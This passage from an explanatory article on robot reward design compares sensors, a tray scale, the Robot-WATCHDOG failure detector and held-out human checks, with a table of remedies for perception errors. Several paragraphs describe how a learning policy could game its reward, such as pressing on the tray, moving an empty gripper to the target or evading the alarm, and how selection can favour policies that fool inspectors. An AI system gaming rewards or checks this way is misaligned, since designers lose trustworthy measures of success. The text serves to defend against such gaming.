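A sensor that works differently from a camera can help with the remaining cases. If each cup weighs 300 grams and the jar weighs 450, a scale under the tray will show 1,050 grams instead of 900 when the jar has replaced one of the three cups. Splitting, merging or hiding cups in the image doesn't affect the scale. But the scale can't distinguish two identical cups, and on its own it would be easy to fool, since the robot could press on the tray with its gripper. The reward should therefore require both the right weight and the right image, with the arm out of the way.

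Success can also be measured from the robot's own joints, without relying on a camera that could misidentify an object. In the lid experiment, Gumbsch and colleagues determined true success from the gripper's position, which had to be within 2.5 centimetres of a target horizontally and 3.5 centimetres vertically. But as *SERL* notes, such rewards assume that the gripper is holding the object firmly. A robot that dropped the lid and moved its empty gripper to the target would receive the full reward. A touch sensor in the gripper could detect that the lid was gone, but not whether the robot had picked up the right lid.

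Each added requirement also rejects some real successes. If three sensors must all detect a success, and each independently misses 5% of successes, the robot gets no reward for about 14% of them. This usually slows learning, but it is safer than rewarding failures, as long as no sensor consistently rejects the best way of doing the task.

### Monitoring how objects move

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) detects failures by comparing the movements of objects with those in successful demonstrations. A vision-language model finds the objects in the first image, and a tracker follows them. The better of its two methods measures how far each object strays from its nearest demonstrated path and whether pairs of objects move together as they did in the demonstrations. The system raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds a limit set with separate demonstrations.

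This can detect when a robot makes normal movements with the wrong object. The alarms had a Matthews correlation with the true failures of 0.68 on recordings from four tasks in an existing dataset and 0.64 on two new tasks. The best rival methods scored 0.22 and 0.33. In one comparison, the system flagged 92% of the faulty moments when a robot set a table, but only 48% when it sorted waste on a conveyor belt. It raised false alarms at about 3% of normal moments in both tasks.

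The system depends on the same kind of perception it might be used to check. The vision-language model identified the objects correctly in 94.4% of cases and gave wrong labels in 1.8%. Starting from correct boxes, the tracker followed 98.3% of objects without interruption, lost 1.0% permanently and confused 0.6% with a neighbour. In the table-setting task, it followed 97.9% of objects perfectly. If its errors are independent, about 8% of scenes with four objects contain at least one tracking error.

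Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that hidden objects, missed detections and identity switches can all cause errors in the failure detector. A designer who uses it to check a reward should therefore give it a different camera or tracker from the one used to compute the reward.

The tests used recorded attempts, so no policy was learning to avoid the alarm. If an alarm reduced the reward, a policy could learn to keep every object close to a demonstrated path while failing in some other way. For example, the system tracks only the centre of each object, so a robot could put a cup down on its side in the right place. The penalty would also discourage the policy from discovering a better method that nobody had demonstrated.

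### Measurements kept out of training

No matter how many safeguards a reward includes, a designer also needs a measurement of the outcome that training never uses. In the drawer experiments, this was the simulator's record of which drawer had moved. In a real kitchen, a person could inspect a random sample of the attempts the reward counted as successes.

Checking a small random sample of rewarded attempts can reveal a serious problem. If 20% of the rewarded attempts are really failures, the chance that 20 random checks find none is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If only 5% are failures, that chance is 36%, and the designer needs 59 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checks have to continue throughout training.

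Such a measurement loses its value if the designer optimizes for it. Training twenty policies and keeping the one with the best inspection results also selects for policies that fool the inspector. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when researchers report a judge's accuracy on the examples they used to tune it, as with Demo2Reward and the video judge. Results on new examples would be more convincing.

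### Which remedies address which errors

Few experiments have tested these remedies against one kind of identification error at a time, so most entries in the table below are inferred from how each remedy works. The table leaves out the check before training and the re-rendering repair because they deal with reward models that ignore which object the instruction names.

| Remedy | Lost tracks | Merges | Identity switches | Wrong classes | Unfamiliar objects |
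|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Can cause more | No | No | If confidence is low | If confidence is low |
| Demo2Reward | No | No | No | If the demonstrations reveal the error | No |
| Retraining on visited states | If the image shows that something is hidden | If the image shows the difference | No | If the image shows the difference | Once the policy has met them |
| ReQueST | If a person notices | If a person notices | No | If a person notices | If the generator can produce them |
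| Inverse reward design | No | No | No | No | If the detector reports them as new |
| Lowest score of several models | If the models disagree | If the models disagree | No | If the models disagree | If the models disagree |
| Lowest reward the evidence allows | Yes | If the tracker reports doubt | If the tracker reports doubt | No | If the detector reports them as unknown |
| More cameras | Yes, if one has a clear view | Yes, if one has a clear view | If one keeps both objects in view | If one view shows the difference | If one view shows the difference |
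| Scale under the tray | Yes, for objects in the tray | Yes, for objects in the tray | If the objects differ in weight | If the weight differs | If the weight differs |
| Robot-WATCHDOG | Inherits them | Inherits them | Inherits them | Inherits them | No, it tracks only listed objects |
| Outcome checks kept out of training | Reveal the effect | Reveal the effect | If the inspector can identify each object | If the inspector can tell the difference | If the inspector can tell the difference |
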